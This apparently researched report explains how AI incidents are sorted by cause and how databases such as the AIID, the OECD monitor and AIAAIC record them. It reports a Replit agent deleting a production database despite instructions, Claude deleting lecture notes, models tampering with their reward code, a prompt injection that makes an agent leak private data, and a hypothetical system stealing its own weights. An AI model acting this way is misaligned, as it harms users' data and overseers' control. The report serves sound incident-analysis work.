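# Sorting AI incidents by cause: malicious users, faulty specifications or unexpected generalization

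## The three causes and the records they are applied to

An AI incident is an event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm, or nearly did. Examples include a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, a false face match that leads to an arrest, and a fraud that uses a cloned voice. Several organisations collect reports of such events in public databases, and researchers can study why AI systems do harm by sorting these incidents by cause. Either a person deliberately used the system to do harm, or the developers gave the system the wrong objective or rules, or the system had adequate ones but behaved unexpectedly when conditions changed. The distinction matters because each cause needs a different remedy. Restricting who may use a system does not correct a badly chosen objective, and correcting the objective does not help a system that fails in unfamiliar conditions.

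Many incidents are hard to assign to a single cause. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a support chatbot that an attacker manipulates into transferring control of an account. This looks like malicious use, because the attacker meant to do harm. But the company had given the chatbot the power to transfer accounts, and if it set no rule about proof of identity, the fault lies in the instructions. If the rule did exist, and the chatbot had followed it with every ordinary customer until the attacker made a request unlike anything in its training, then the chatbot failed to apply a sound rule to a new situation. The guide files the case under "security", which it lists alongside "misuse" and "failure", and treats these headings as aids to analysis that may overlap.

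### Definitions and examples

Malicious use means using an AI system to cause harm intentionally. Christopher Woolcott used ChatGPT to forge documents and invent identities for a fake £154 million takeover bid for Touchstone Exploration, hoping to profit from a change in its share price. A British court convicted him, according to the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a database run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The conviction establishes his intent, and there is no sign that ChatGPT malfunctioned.

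Misspecification is harm that occurs because the objective, instructions or rules given to the system required or allowed the wrong behaviour. Between 2014 and 2017, Amazon reportedly developed a tool to score job applicants and trained it on a decade of résumés, most of them from men. The tool allegedly showed gender bias in its rankings, according to the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page. If the training rewarded similarity to past applicants, it encouraged that bias. But this is misspecification only if the training data count as part of the specification. Someone who defines the specification as what Amazon wanted, presumably good hires of either sex, would say that the specification was fine and the tool departed from it.

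Misgeneralization is harm caused when a system with an adequate specification behaves in an unintended way in conditions unlike those it was trained or tested on. The clearest examples come from laboratories, where the experimenters know both the specification and the training conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in a simulated world. The reward was correctly specified, since the agent earned it only for visiting the spheres in the right order, which varied between episodes. During training, an expert bot always took the correct order, so the agent could earn reward by following it. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, steering competently around obstacles while accumulating penalties that it could observe.

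When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Shah and colleagues distinguish this failure from *goal* misgeneralization because the agent's skills broke down, whereas the agent with the anti-expert kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal. The wider definition used for sorting incidents covers both failures.

Another of their experiments shows how to tell a bad objective from narrow training. In a grid game, an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields at the expense of apples in longer episodes, after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes did not. Both agents had the same reward, so the reward cannot explain the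 difference, but nobody can run this comparison from a newspaper report.

### A decision procedure

The definitions can be turned into three questions, which a coder (a person or language model that reads an incident report and assigns labels to it) asks in this order:

1. Did a person intend the harm and use the system to bring it about? If so, the cause is malicious use.
2. If nobody did, did the system do what its specification asked for or allowed? If so, the cause is misspecification.
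3. If it did not, was the situation unlike those of its training and testing? If so, the cause is misgeneralization.

The order of the questions alone decides some cases. Coders classify the manipulated chatbot as malicious use because they ask about intent first. A coder who began with the specification could call the same event misspecification while agreeing on all the facts. This is one reason people disagree over whether an incident has a single cause.

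It also seems better to count behaviour as "allowed" only where an instruction or rule, read in the ordinary way, covers it. In November 2026 the OECD's monitor listed a case in which Anthropic's Claude deleted a year's worth of a law professor's lecture notes during a routine editing task. He later recovered them. The professor did not ask for the deletion, but Claude evidently had the access it needed to delete files. A coder who counts anything the system was able to do as "allowed" will call this misspecification, and will hardly ever reach the question about unfamiliar conditions for any incident.

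Some incidents fit none of the three causes. The largest group of these is deployment failures, in which harm comes from how an organisation placed, configured or supervised a system. An employee of South Korea's Public Procurement Service uploaded photographs of 189 evaluation committee members to ChatGPT while developing and testing an AI system, breaching their privacy. Nobody seems to have intended harm. ChatGPT accepted the files, as it is built to do, so a coder who follows the questions literally must answer that the system did what its specification allowed and record misspecification. Yet the obvious remedy is for the employer to set or enforce a rule about what staff may upload, rather than to change ChatGPT's objective.

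The three causes also leave out incidents in which a system simply lacks capability. Atherton and McGregor mention a legal drafting tool that fabricates authority, which then ends up in a court filing. Nobody intended harm, the tool was not supposed to invent cases, and the situation was not unusual, since such a tool is meant for drafting legal documents. None of the three causes applies, so the incident has no label. A coder without an "other" category will be tempted to label it misgeneralization, which would inflate that class with systems that are merely unreliable at their ordinary work.

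Often the coder cannot answer the questions. On 9 November 2026 an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, detected an oncoming large vehicle, swerved left to avoid it and struck a stone wall. The city's notice, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, gives the cause as unknown and under investigation. The bus may have followed a rule that gave too much room to oncoming traffic, its developers may never have tested it on a street like that one, or it may judge distances badly everywhere. A coder can rule out malice with some confidence but has no evidence for choosing among these explanations. In general, prosecutors and victims talk about intent in public, while the developer holds the evidence about specifications and training conditions.

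### Three public collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened in November 2020, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs it, with Sean McGregor as executive director and Daniel Atherton as lead editor. The founders took aviation as their model. But air accident investigators have flight data and expert inquiries, as the AIID's page *Defining an “AI Incident”* explains, while the AIID has neither and relies on published sources, mostly written by other people for other purposes.

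The AIID counts as an incident any event of alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Anyone may submit a source. An editor then checks whether it describes a specific event and identifies an AI system, whether the system helped to cause the harm, whether there was harm or a credible near miss, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. For the causal check, Atherton and McGregor recommend a but-for test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The test is deliberately loose, so the system need not be the main cause, and calling it "implicated" does not mean that anyone was found to be at fault.

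An event usually counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot behaving dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power qualifies, but a robot detecting its own abnormal movement and shutting down usually does not. Hazards that have not yet led to any event belong to a separate class, "issues".

A source that passes becomes a *report*, and the editor attaches it to an *incident ID*, which is the database's short account of the event. Later articles, lawsuits and official findings about the same event join the same ID. For each new ID, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the alleged developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out speculation about motives and any technical claim that the sources do not establish. This is sound practice for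 an archive of allegations, but the description often leaves out the cause as a result, so a coder has to read the underlying reports to find it.

By mid-November 2026 the newest incident was number 1828. The true count is probably a little lower, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) put the total at 1,460 in the spring. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 148 new IDs for May to July, but some are for much older events, so the rate of additions is a poor measure of how often harm occurs. The collection also depends heavily on Atherton, whom the AI Incident Database's *About* page credits with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 for anonymous contributors and 93 for the next named contributor. Relying on one editor probably makes the records more consistent, but any blind spots he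 has will affect the whole collection.

The records differ enormously in how many people they involve. Incident 1824 covers a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people, while Incident 1819 covers an altered video of one Slovenian surgeon. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty of counting incidents with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. The percentage of incidents attributed to a given cause depends on such choices.

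The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) works on a larger scale and with far less human labour. An OECD expert group develops it with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. An event counts as an *incident* only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has led, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If the system could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not, the event is a *hazard*.

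Language models do the sorting. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then label the individual articles, and if most of these disagree with the group's label, the majority label replaces it. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and other details from three articles. It also compares the new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor to see whether they belong together. The OECD reports that about 1,000 groups a day yield between 10 and 30 incidents or hazards.

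AIM held about 18,935 incidents and hazards on 10 November 2026. That total needs some discounting before it is compared with the AIID's, because many of the entries are hazards. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* counted 14,530 entries in the spring, of which 5,312, or 37 per cent, were hazards. Newer hazards include Microsoft's lobbying over Chinese data-centre components and a forecast of job losses in Germany. A single entry can also be inconsistent about which label applies. The summary of a police warning from Hyderabad describes hackers' use of AI agents as "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the explanation beneath it classes the event as a hazard because no harm has yet occurred.

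AIM gathers articles for only four days after an event, and the OECD acknowledges that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, which inflates the count. A worse problem for studying causes is that an entry tends to preserve the first account of what went wrong, because AIM's models write the summary when the entry is created and investigators rarely finish within four days. The AIID can add an official finding to the original incident, but only if someone submits it.

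The third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, takes its name from "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". It began in June 2019 as a private project about reputational risk and grew into an independent public-interest initiative, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* entry in a catalogue of AI tools. It is curated by hand, and anyone can propose an entry through the form *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, where AIAAIC says it is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a controversy. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote its definition of an incident, which covers any sudden event that comes to public notice as a loss, a crisis or a similar upset and that "causes or potentially causes harm". The repository's scope is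 broad because potential harm is enough and the system may be simple automation. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 1,478 entries from the repository, so it contains at least that many.

The three collections overlap, so their totals cannot be added. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, joined records that share an AIID number or an article's web address, then used a language model to judge which of the remaining records describe the same event. The model had to keep records separate when in doubt, because a false match would erase an incident. Counts made this way will run slightly high, since any missed match leaves a duplicate.

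None of the AIID, AIM and AIAAIC sorts its records by the three causes. The AIID comes closest, because it hosts classification schemes contributed by outside groups. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme has a field for technical failures. The scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository has fields for whether a human or an AI was responsible and whether the outcome was intended, which mostly show whether an incident was malicious but not whether a specification was faulty. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, only 188 of more than 750 incidents had a Goals, Methods and Failures classification, and Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that no scheme yet covered the full database. According to the comparison in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), AIM and AIAAIC record attributes such as harm, severity and sector. Anyone who wants to know what share of incidents each cause accounts for must therefore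 assign causes to the records themselves.

### Measuring agreement between coders

If two coders independently label the same incidents and often disagree, their labels depend more on the coder than on the incident. The simplest check is the percentage of incidents on which they agree, but this overstates their reliability when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose two coders each label 90 of 100 incidents as malicious use and 10 as something else, choosing at random without reading them. They will still agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

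Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The following table uses invented figures to show how two coders might label 100 incidents.

| | B: malicious use | B: misspecification | B: misgeneralization | Total for A |
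|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: malicious use | 54 | 5 | 1 | 60 |
| A: misspecification | 4 | 17 | 9 | 30 |
| A: misgeneralization | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Total for B | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

The coders agree on the 54 + 17 + 5 = 76 incidents along the diagonal, so observed agreement is 0.76. Multiplying the two coders' shares for each cause and adding the results gives a chance agreement of 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.45. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or 0.56.

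A single agreement figure can hide which distinctions the coders find difficult. Merging the two non-malicious causes raises the number of incidents they agree on to 88 and kappa to 0.75. Among the 34 incidents that both coders considered non-malicious, they agree on the cause of 22, and kappa is only 0.22. The coders can recognise malice, but they are not much better than chance at telling a bad specification from bad generalization.

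Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Kappa calculates chance from each coder's own totals, whereas alpha pools all the labels and uses the probability that two drawn at random differ. In the table, the pool holds 200 labels, of which 120 are malicious use, 55 misspecification and 25 misgeneralization, so that probability is 0.55. Observed disagreement is 0.24, so alpha is also 0.56. The two measures are usually close in a simple case like this. Alpha has the advantage that it handles any number of coders and works even when a coder skipped an incident. It can also give some disagreements more weight than others, which is useful for a scale such as severity but not for causes that have no natural order.

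By the usual convention, from Krippendorff, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions and values from 0.67 to 0.80 support tentative ones. Below 0.67, the labels are too unreliable to support conclusions. Researchers often apply the same limits to kappa, although some prefer a more lenient 1977 scale by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, on which anything above 0.60 counts as "substantial". The limits are rules of thumb, and high agreement does not make the labels correct, since two coders who read the same mistaken news story can make the same mistake. By Krippendorff's standard, the invented coders could draw tentative conclusions about how many incidents were malicious, but their labels are too unreliable for them to publish a breakdown of the other incidents by cause.

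## Whether an incident has a single cause

Two coders may disagree about an incident's cause because the sources leave out relevant facts, or because the incident had several causes and the scheme allows only one. Better reporting would supply the missing facts, but coders would still have to choose which of several real causes to record.

### The case for sorting by cause

The main argument for sorting anyway is that different causes need different remedies. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, build Google DeepMind's safety plan on this idea. The plan concerns severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean AI that matches very skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They say, however, that their four groups apply to harm from AI in general:

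- Misuse: a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. The developer can restrict access, monitor use and stop thieves from copying the model.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The remedies are better oversight during training and controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line that it does not know needs maintenance. Ordinary safety engineering helps here, including testing, staged deployment and automatic checks on each action.
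- Structural risks: harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it. These often need new norms or institutions.

The categories group incidents by which actor, if any, intends harm, not by the kind of damage. The same attack on a power grid therefore needs different remedies depending on whether a hacker ordered it or the AI system acted against everyone's wishes.

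Some remedies may work against each other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an AGI that reliably does what its operators want is also more useful to operators with bad aims. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although others need not. Their argument is mostly about future systems, but they say a milder version of the tradeoff might exist today. If it does, a database that lumped misuse and misalignment together could lead a developer to reduce one while worsening the other.

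Shah, Irpan and colleagues state that their division is "not a categorization", because the groups overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which would be both misuse and misalignment. In such cases they expect developers to use the mitigations for both. That works for planning, but it does not help a coder who may give each incident only one label.

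The definitions from Shah, Irpan and colleagues also depend on facts that a coder can rarely find out. Whether a harm is misalignment or a mistake depends on what the system "knew", a word they use broadly. A system "knows" a reason for its behaviour if the reason is present in the system or its training, even if the system cannot put the reason into words and researchers would have to find it in the model's internal activity. If a system jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake.

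### Negligence and incentives

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objects to the common two-way division of existential risk ("x-risk", the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) into accident and misuse. He argues that calling a disaster an accident absolves the people who built and released the system, although they should have known better and some almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that someone wanted the disaster, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects negligent deployment by people who accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He calls most of this risk "structural" and compares it to climate change.

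Several readers replied that "accident" does not excuse anyone. Rohin Shah, first author on both the DeepMind plan and *Goal Misgeneralization*, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, the word "structural" suggests that nobody in particular did wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that, without the structural framing, people would conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives to be less careful.

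Rob Bensinger defended the distinction, which he thinks depends on whether the developers intended the bad outcome. If someone tried to become a dictator with the help of an AI system and lost control of it, Bensinger would call this an accident, because the person's aims no longer matter once they cannot achieve them. The decision procedure for the three causes gives the same answer, as long as its question about intent refers to the harm that actually occurred. Bensinger also opposed replacing "accident" with "recklessness", because researchers who do not feel reckless would assume the warning was not about them.

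Steven Byrnes wanted to keep some distinction between accident and misuse because newcomers tend to assume that an AI catastrophe requires somebody to want one. But he agreed that the two categories do not cover everything. In a war with AGIs on both sides, humanity might die in the crossfire even though each system did what its generals asked and neither side was a "bad actor". Krueger clarified that he objects mainly to treating the two terms as the only options.

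The replies seem right about the word "accident", but Krueger is right that the division leaves out negligence, as do the three causes used for sorting incidents. Negligence can accompany any of the three, since a company can neglect to screen its users, check its system's objective or test the system in unfamiliar conditions. Commercial pressure can lead to all three failures. It therefore seems best to record negligence and incentives in separate fields rather than as competing causes.

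The first taxonomy that CSET contributed to the AI Incident Database has an intent field with the values "accident", "unclear" and "deliberate or expected". A harm that a company foresaw and tolerated therefore gets the same label as one that somebody set out to cause. This fits Krueger's view that a known side effect is not an accident, but it makes the field a poor measure of malicious use.

### What "mostly" could mean

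Recording whichever cause was mostly responsible has no clear meaning when the harm required two causes together. In the example of the manipulated support chatbot, suppose that attackers succeed 30 per cent of the time if it has no identity check, and never if it has one. Stopping the attackers would prevent all of the harm, and so would adding the check. Any division of responsibility between the two causes, including an equal split, is therefore only a convention.

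Calling one cause the "main" cause means more if one remedy works better than the other. If adding a check cuts the success rate of attacks from 30 to 10 per cent, it prevents two thirds of the harm, while stopping the attackers prevents all of it. But a stricter check that blocked every attack would make the two remedies equal, without changing anything about the original incident. The "main" cause therefore depends on which remedies the person classifying the incident compares, and news reports hardly ever include the figures needed to compare them.

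The same difficulty arises within a single model. Ngo (2022), in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, suggests separating failures caused mainly by wrong training rewards from those caused mainly by inductive biases, which lead a learning system to favour one of several patterns that fit its training. He calls this division rough because both factors contribute to everything the system does. Shah, Irpan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained models in settings where minor tricks, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, earned reward. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward. The faulty rewards encouraged cheating and the models extended it to a new situation, so it is hard to say whether the rewards or the generalization was the main cause.

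### The boundary between misspecification and misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives, which makes the boundary between specification faults and generalization faults more precise. The *ideal objective* is what the designers wanted, the *design objective* is what they used to build the system, and the *revealed objective* is the one that best describes what the system does. The specification is at fault when the design objective differs from the ideal objective, and generalization is at fault when the revealed objective differs from the design objective.

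To apply this to an incident, a coder needs to identify the situation, the act the designers would have wanted and the act the system performed. The coder then asks how the specification ranks the two acts in that situation. If s(x, a) is the score that the specification gives to act a in situation x, there are three main possibilities:

- If s(x, intended act) > s(x, observed act), the system departed from a sound specification, and the fault is misgeneralization.
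- If s(x, observed act) > s(x, intended act), the system did what the specification favoured, and the fault is misspecification.
- If nobody defined s for situation x, the facts do not decide between them.

If the two acts score the same, the specification allowed the wrong one, which also counts as misspecification.

A system can do well throughout training and then act against the objective it was trained on. This can happen because two versions of a model may perform equally well on the training data and differently elsewhere. Inductive biases and chance, such as the random numbers that training starts from, determine which version the developer gets. The specification may clearly distinguish the two versions in a new situation, but training could not use that distinction if the situation never came up.

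The test can overturn a first impression. In another experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. As the agent became good at chopping, it usually cut down the whole forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time. Chopping sustainably earns more over time, so the specification ranked the intended behaviour higher. Shah and colleagues class the case as misgeneralization, though a journalist would probably blame the reward because it was given for chopping. Early in training the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so it had not learned to hold back.

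InstructGPT is a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. It was presumably meant to refuse, so how the incident should be classified depends on how the training process would have scored a refusal compared with the advice.

If the labellers, who compared answers during training, would have preferred a refusal, then the specification favoured the intended act and the fault is misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues suspect that the model saw few harmful questions in this stage of training. On innocent questions, "give an informative answer" works as well as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful", so the model could have learned either.

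If the labellers would have preferred the advice, the model gave the kind of answer that its training rewarded, and the fault is misspecification. That preference is plausible, because InstructGPT's developers told the labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training.

The third possibility is that there was no settled ranking. One of InstructGPT's developers told Shah and colleagues privately that, as a guess, the rewards for such questions were noisy because some labellers preferred the harmful answer and others did not. Shah and colleagues therefore leave the case open. A coder who has only a screenshot of the answer has little chance of settling it.

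The missing ranking is probably a common problem. Ngo points out that the original reward is easy to apply when the new situation resembles the old one, as when a system trained to play Go against an AI plays a human. When the situations differ greatly, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward that can give different answers.

Another post, *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment*, attributes much of the disagreement to unstated expectations. If a narrow AI system kidnapped someone, people would feel that it should have learned not to without being told, so they would blame its training process. With an AGI, they might expect the reward function to rule out kidnapping. The post recommends deciding in advance what the reward function and the training process are each responsible for. Coders need a similar convention for deployed products because, as with Amazon's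 hiring tool, the label can depend on what counts as the specification, which might be the company's published aims, its instructions to labellers or a customer's prompt.

### Three tie-breaking rules

When an incident has several causes, someone classifying it can record the one nearest the harm, the one that would have been easiest to remove, or all of them. The choice matters for an incident in July 2025, when a coding agent made by Replit deleted SaaStr's production database, although nobody had attacked the system. The deletion happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, the user had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. But its task seemed to require a database change, and it had credentials for the live database, which was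 used for both development and the public site.

The immediate cause of the harm was the agent's decision to run the destructive commands. The user's instructions forbade this, so the agent violated its specification. Someone classifying the incident would record misgeneralization if the situation was unlike the agent's training, or "other" if the agent is unreliable at following such instructions.

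Versions of this rule are already in use. Wang and colleagues label incidents by the cause closest to the agent's decision, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, records the failure that "most proximally contributed". The rule is convenient because news stories usually describe the last step before the harm, but it discards earlier faults. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, deleting the wrong database counts as "wrong target" even if the task was unclear, which is a fault in the instructions. If widely used, the rule will probably undercount misspecification. It also tends to leave out organisations, though in one of the three case studies in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the institution that deployed the system was best placed to prevent the harm.

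The easiest cause to remove was probably the shared database, since giving the development work its own copy is routine. Under this rule, the same incident becomes a deployment failure. There is some evidence that a separate database would have prevented it. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident with current models and compared it with a control that differed only in having a separate temporary database. The models wiped the production data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

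Ngo proposes a related test for failures within a model: how much would the training rewards have had to change to prevent the misbehaviour? The rewards were at fault if correcting a few training examples would have been enough, and the inductive biases were at fault if hardly any change to the rewards would have worked. The test points directly to a remedy, but Ngo acknowledges that its results can change over time. As developers learn to reward a wider range of things, they can correct more failures through rewards, so the label on an old incident could change. The difficulty of a fix also depends on who would have to make it. And if an easily added filter would have stopped ChatGPT from forging documents for the fake Touchstone takeover bid, the incident would be attributed under this rule to the missing filter rather than to the man the court convicted.

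A coder allowed to use several labels would record both the agent's departure from its instructions and the deployment failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) supports this approach with the example of a prompt injection attack, in which text on a malicious web page makes an AI agent send a user's private information to a third party. The malicious page and the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads are both contributing factors. Blocking the page and filtering the input are complementary remedies, so a single label would hide one of them. Sidhu and colleagues argue similarly that a database can use several taxonomies at once because they answer different questions.

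When coders record several labels per incident, the shares no longer add up to 100 per cent, and cautious coders may tick every box. Even so, this seems the best of the three rules. Researchers can later reduce several labels to one, using whichever rule suits their question, but they cannot recover causes that nobody recorded. If they publish a single-cause breakdown, they should say which rule produced it, since the Replit incident alone can count as misgeneralization, "other" or a deployment failure, depending on the rule.

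### How existing labels map onto the three causes

Similar category names can mean different things in different schemes. In CSET's first taxonomy for the AI Incident Database, "specification" covers any behaviour that did not match the true intentions of the designer or operator. This includes misgeneralization, because the agent that followed the wrong bot in the coloured-spheres experiment was not doing what its designers intended. The taxonomy's "robustness" label covers unsafe behaviour caused by the environment or the inputs, which could include an attacker's message.

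The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) scheme is more technical. Its failure causes include concept drift, in which the world changes after training, and insufficient training data (*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, coders using the scheme are encouraged to separate what is known from what is only likely, which is useful when the developer has not disclosed the cause. The risk domains on the database's *MIT* page mix causes, such as "Malicious Actors & Misuse", with harms, such as "Misinformation".

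The table sorts selected labels from each scheme by cause. A dash means none of the selected labels fits, and "partly" means the label also covers other causes.

| Scheme | Malicious use | Misspecification | Misgeneralization | Does not map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah, Irpan and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment (partly) | Misalignment (partly); mistakes (partly) | Structural risks |
| CSET's first taxonomy | Deliberate or expected (partly) | Specification (partly) | Specification (partly); robustness (partly) | Assurance (inadequate monitoring or control) |
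| GMF | – | Insufficient training data (partly) | Concept drift; insufficient training data (partly) | – |
| MIT risk domains | Malicious actors and misuse | AI system safety, failures and limitations (partly) | AI system safety, failures and limitations (partly) | Misinformation; discrimination and toxicity |
| Wang and colleagues | Untrusted instruction (partly) | – | Goal overreach (partly); instruction disregard (partly) | Unchecked authority; fabrication |
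| *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* | Malicious use | – | – | Hallucination or fabrication; overreliance |
| *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* | Contextual factors (partly) | System factors (partly) | Cognitive errors (partly) | Contextual factors such as available tools |

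## Samples of incidents coded by people

The most direct way to estimate how often each cause occurs is to have people read incident reports and label them. Researchers have done this with samples of 41 to 1,331 incidents. The samples from 2021 and 2022 predate ChatGPT, so they are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how much a count depends on the wording of a label.

### Malicious intent in the early database

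Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed the 92 incidents then in the AIID and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. In three, social media users or creators manipulated AI systems into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. Two were hacks, one of a biometric check and one to steal cryptocurrency. In another, somebody used AI-generated video and audio to misrepresent a public official. Williams and Yampolskiy treat the AI itself as the malicious party in the last two. In one, computer-controlled opponents in a video game exploited a bug to overpower human players. In the other, Wikipedia bots kept making competing edits on behalf of creators with different goals.

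Williams and Yampolskiy conclude that, if these examples are representative, malicious intent causes less than 10 per cent of incidents. The exact figure is 8.7 per cent, or 6.5 per cent without the game and the Wikipedia bots, which do not fit the definition of malicious use because no person seems to have intended harm. The count takes up one paragraph of a paper about other matters, and they do not divide the other 84 incidents by cause.

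CSET's first taxonomy dates from the same year, so its sample of 100 incidents probably overlaps heavily with theirs. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, the coders found a specification problem in 45 incidents, a robustness problem in 35 and an assurance problem in 16, and marked the cause of 22 as unknown. These figures add up to 118 because an incident can have more than one label. If coders never combined "unknown" with another label, the other 96 labels were spread over at most 78 incidents, so at least nine incidents had more than one.

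CSET's "specification" and "robustness" labels are too broad for the 45 and 35 incidents to serve as counts of misspecification and misgeneralization.

The same taxonomy classes 72 incidents as accidents, 24 as unclear and only 4 as "deliberate or expected". This field records whether the system acted roughly as expected from the point of view of someone responsible for it, which the taxonomy defines as someone with operational control. A person who tricks a company's chatbot from outside has no such control, so the attack counts as an accident if the company did not expect the result. The 4 incidents are therefore not a count of malicious use.

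Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours, after users provoked it into posting racist and antisemitic messages. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* page shows that CSET's coders gave Tay all three technical labels. Each label is defensible because Microsoft did not want the messages, the users' input produced them, and Microsoft could not adequately control the bot while it was running. By CSET's definition of intent, Tay would be an accident. But a coder who begins by asking whether anyone intended the harm could call it malicious use, and the case seems to fit Williams and Yampolskiy's description of users who made bots produce hate speech.

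CSET dropped the three technical labels from its second taxonomy. Annotators now use the intent field to record whether anyone developed or deployed the AI system to perform the harm and, if so, whether the harm that occurred was the expected one, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page. This definition is clearer, but it still doesn't cover the people who provoked Tay, because they neither developed nor deployed the bot. The database describes the same procedure for both taxonomies: two annotators label each incident independently, colleagues review the labels, and there is a random check before publication. The description was evidently written for the second taxonomy, so CSET may not have followed it for the first.

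The second taxonomy also has a stricter test of what counts as AI harm. An entity must have experienced a harm, and that harm must be directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Many incidents in the AIID fail this test, and the share that fails varies by sector. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page lists 15 incidents in education, of which 6 meet the definition, and 28 in transport and storage, of which 21 do. Tightening the definition of harm therefore changes the mix of systems in a sample, and probably the mix of causes too.

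CSET applied this taxonomy to more than 200 incidents, but CSET acknowledged in October 2025 that it had not chosen them at random. It then drew a random sample of 200 from the AIID to check a new list of six "mechanisms" of harm. Three are intentional:

- Harm by design, in which the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose.
- Misuse, in which a user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions.
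- Attacks on AI systems, in which a cyberattack causes the harmful behaviour.

The other three are unintentional: errors by the AI system, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which results from deploying a system in a particular setting even if it works properly. This scheme counts a malicious outsider as a source of intentional harm, which the earlier intent fields did not. But it has its own bias toward unintentional harm, because developers' and deployers' decisions are rarely public, and CSET's coders assumed that a harm was unintended when they could not tell.

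### Marking what coders know and what they infer

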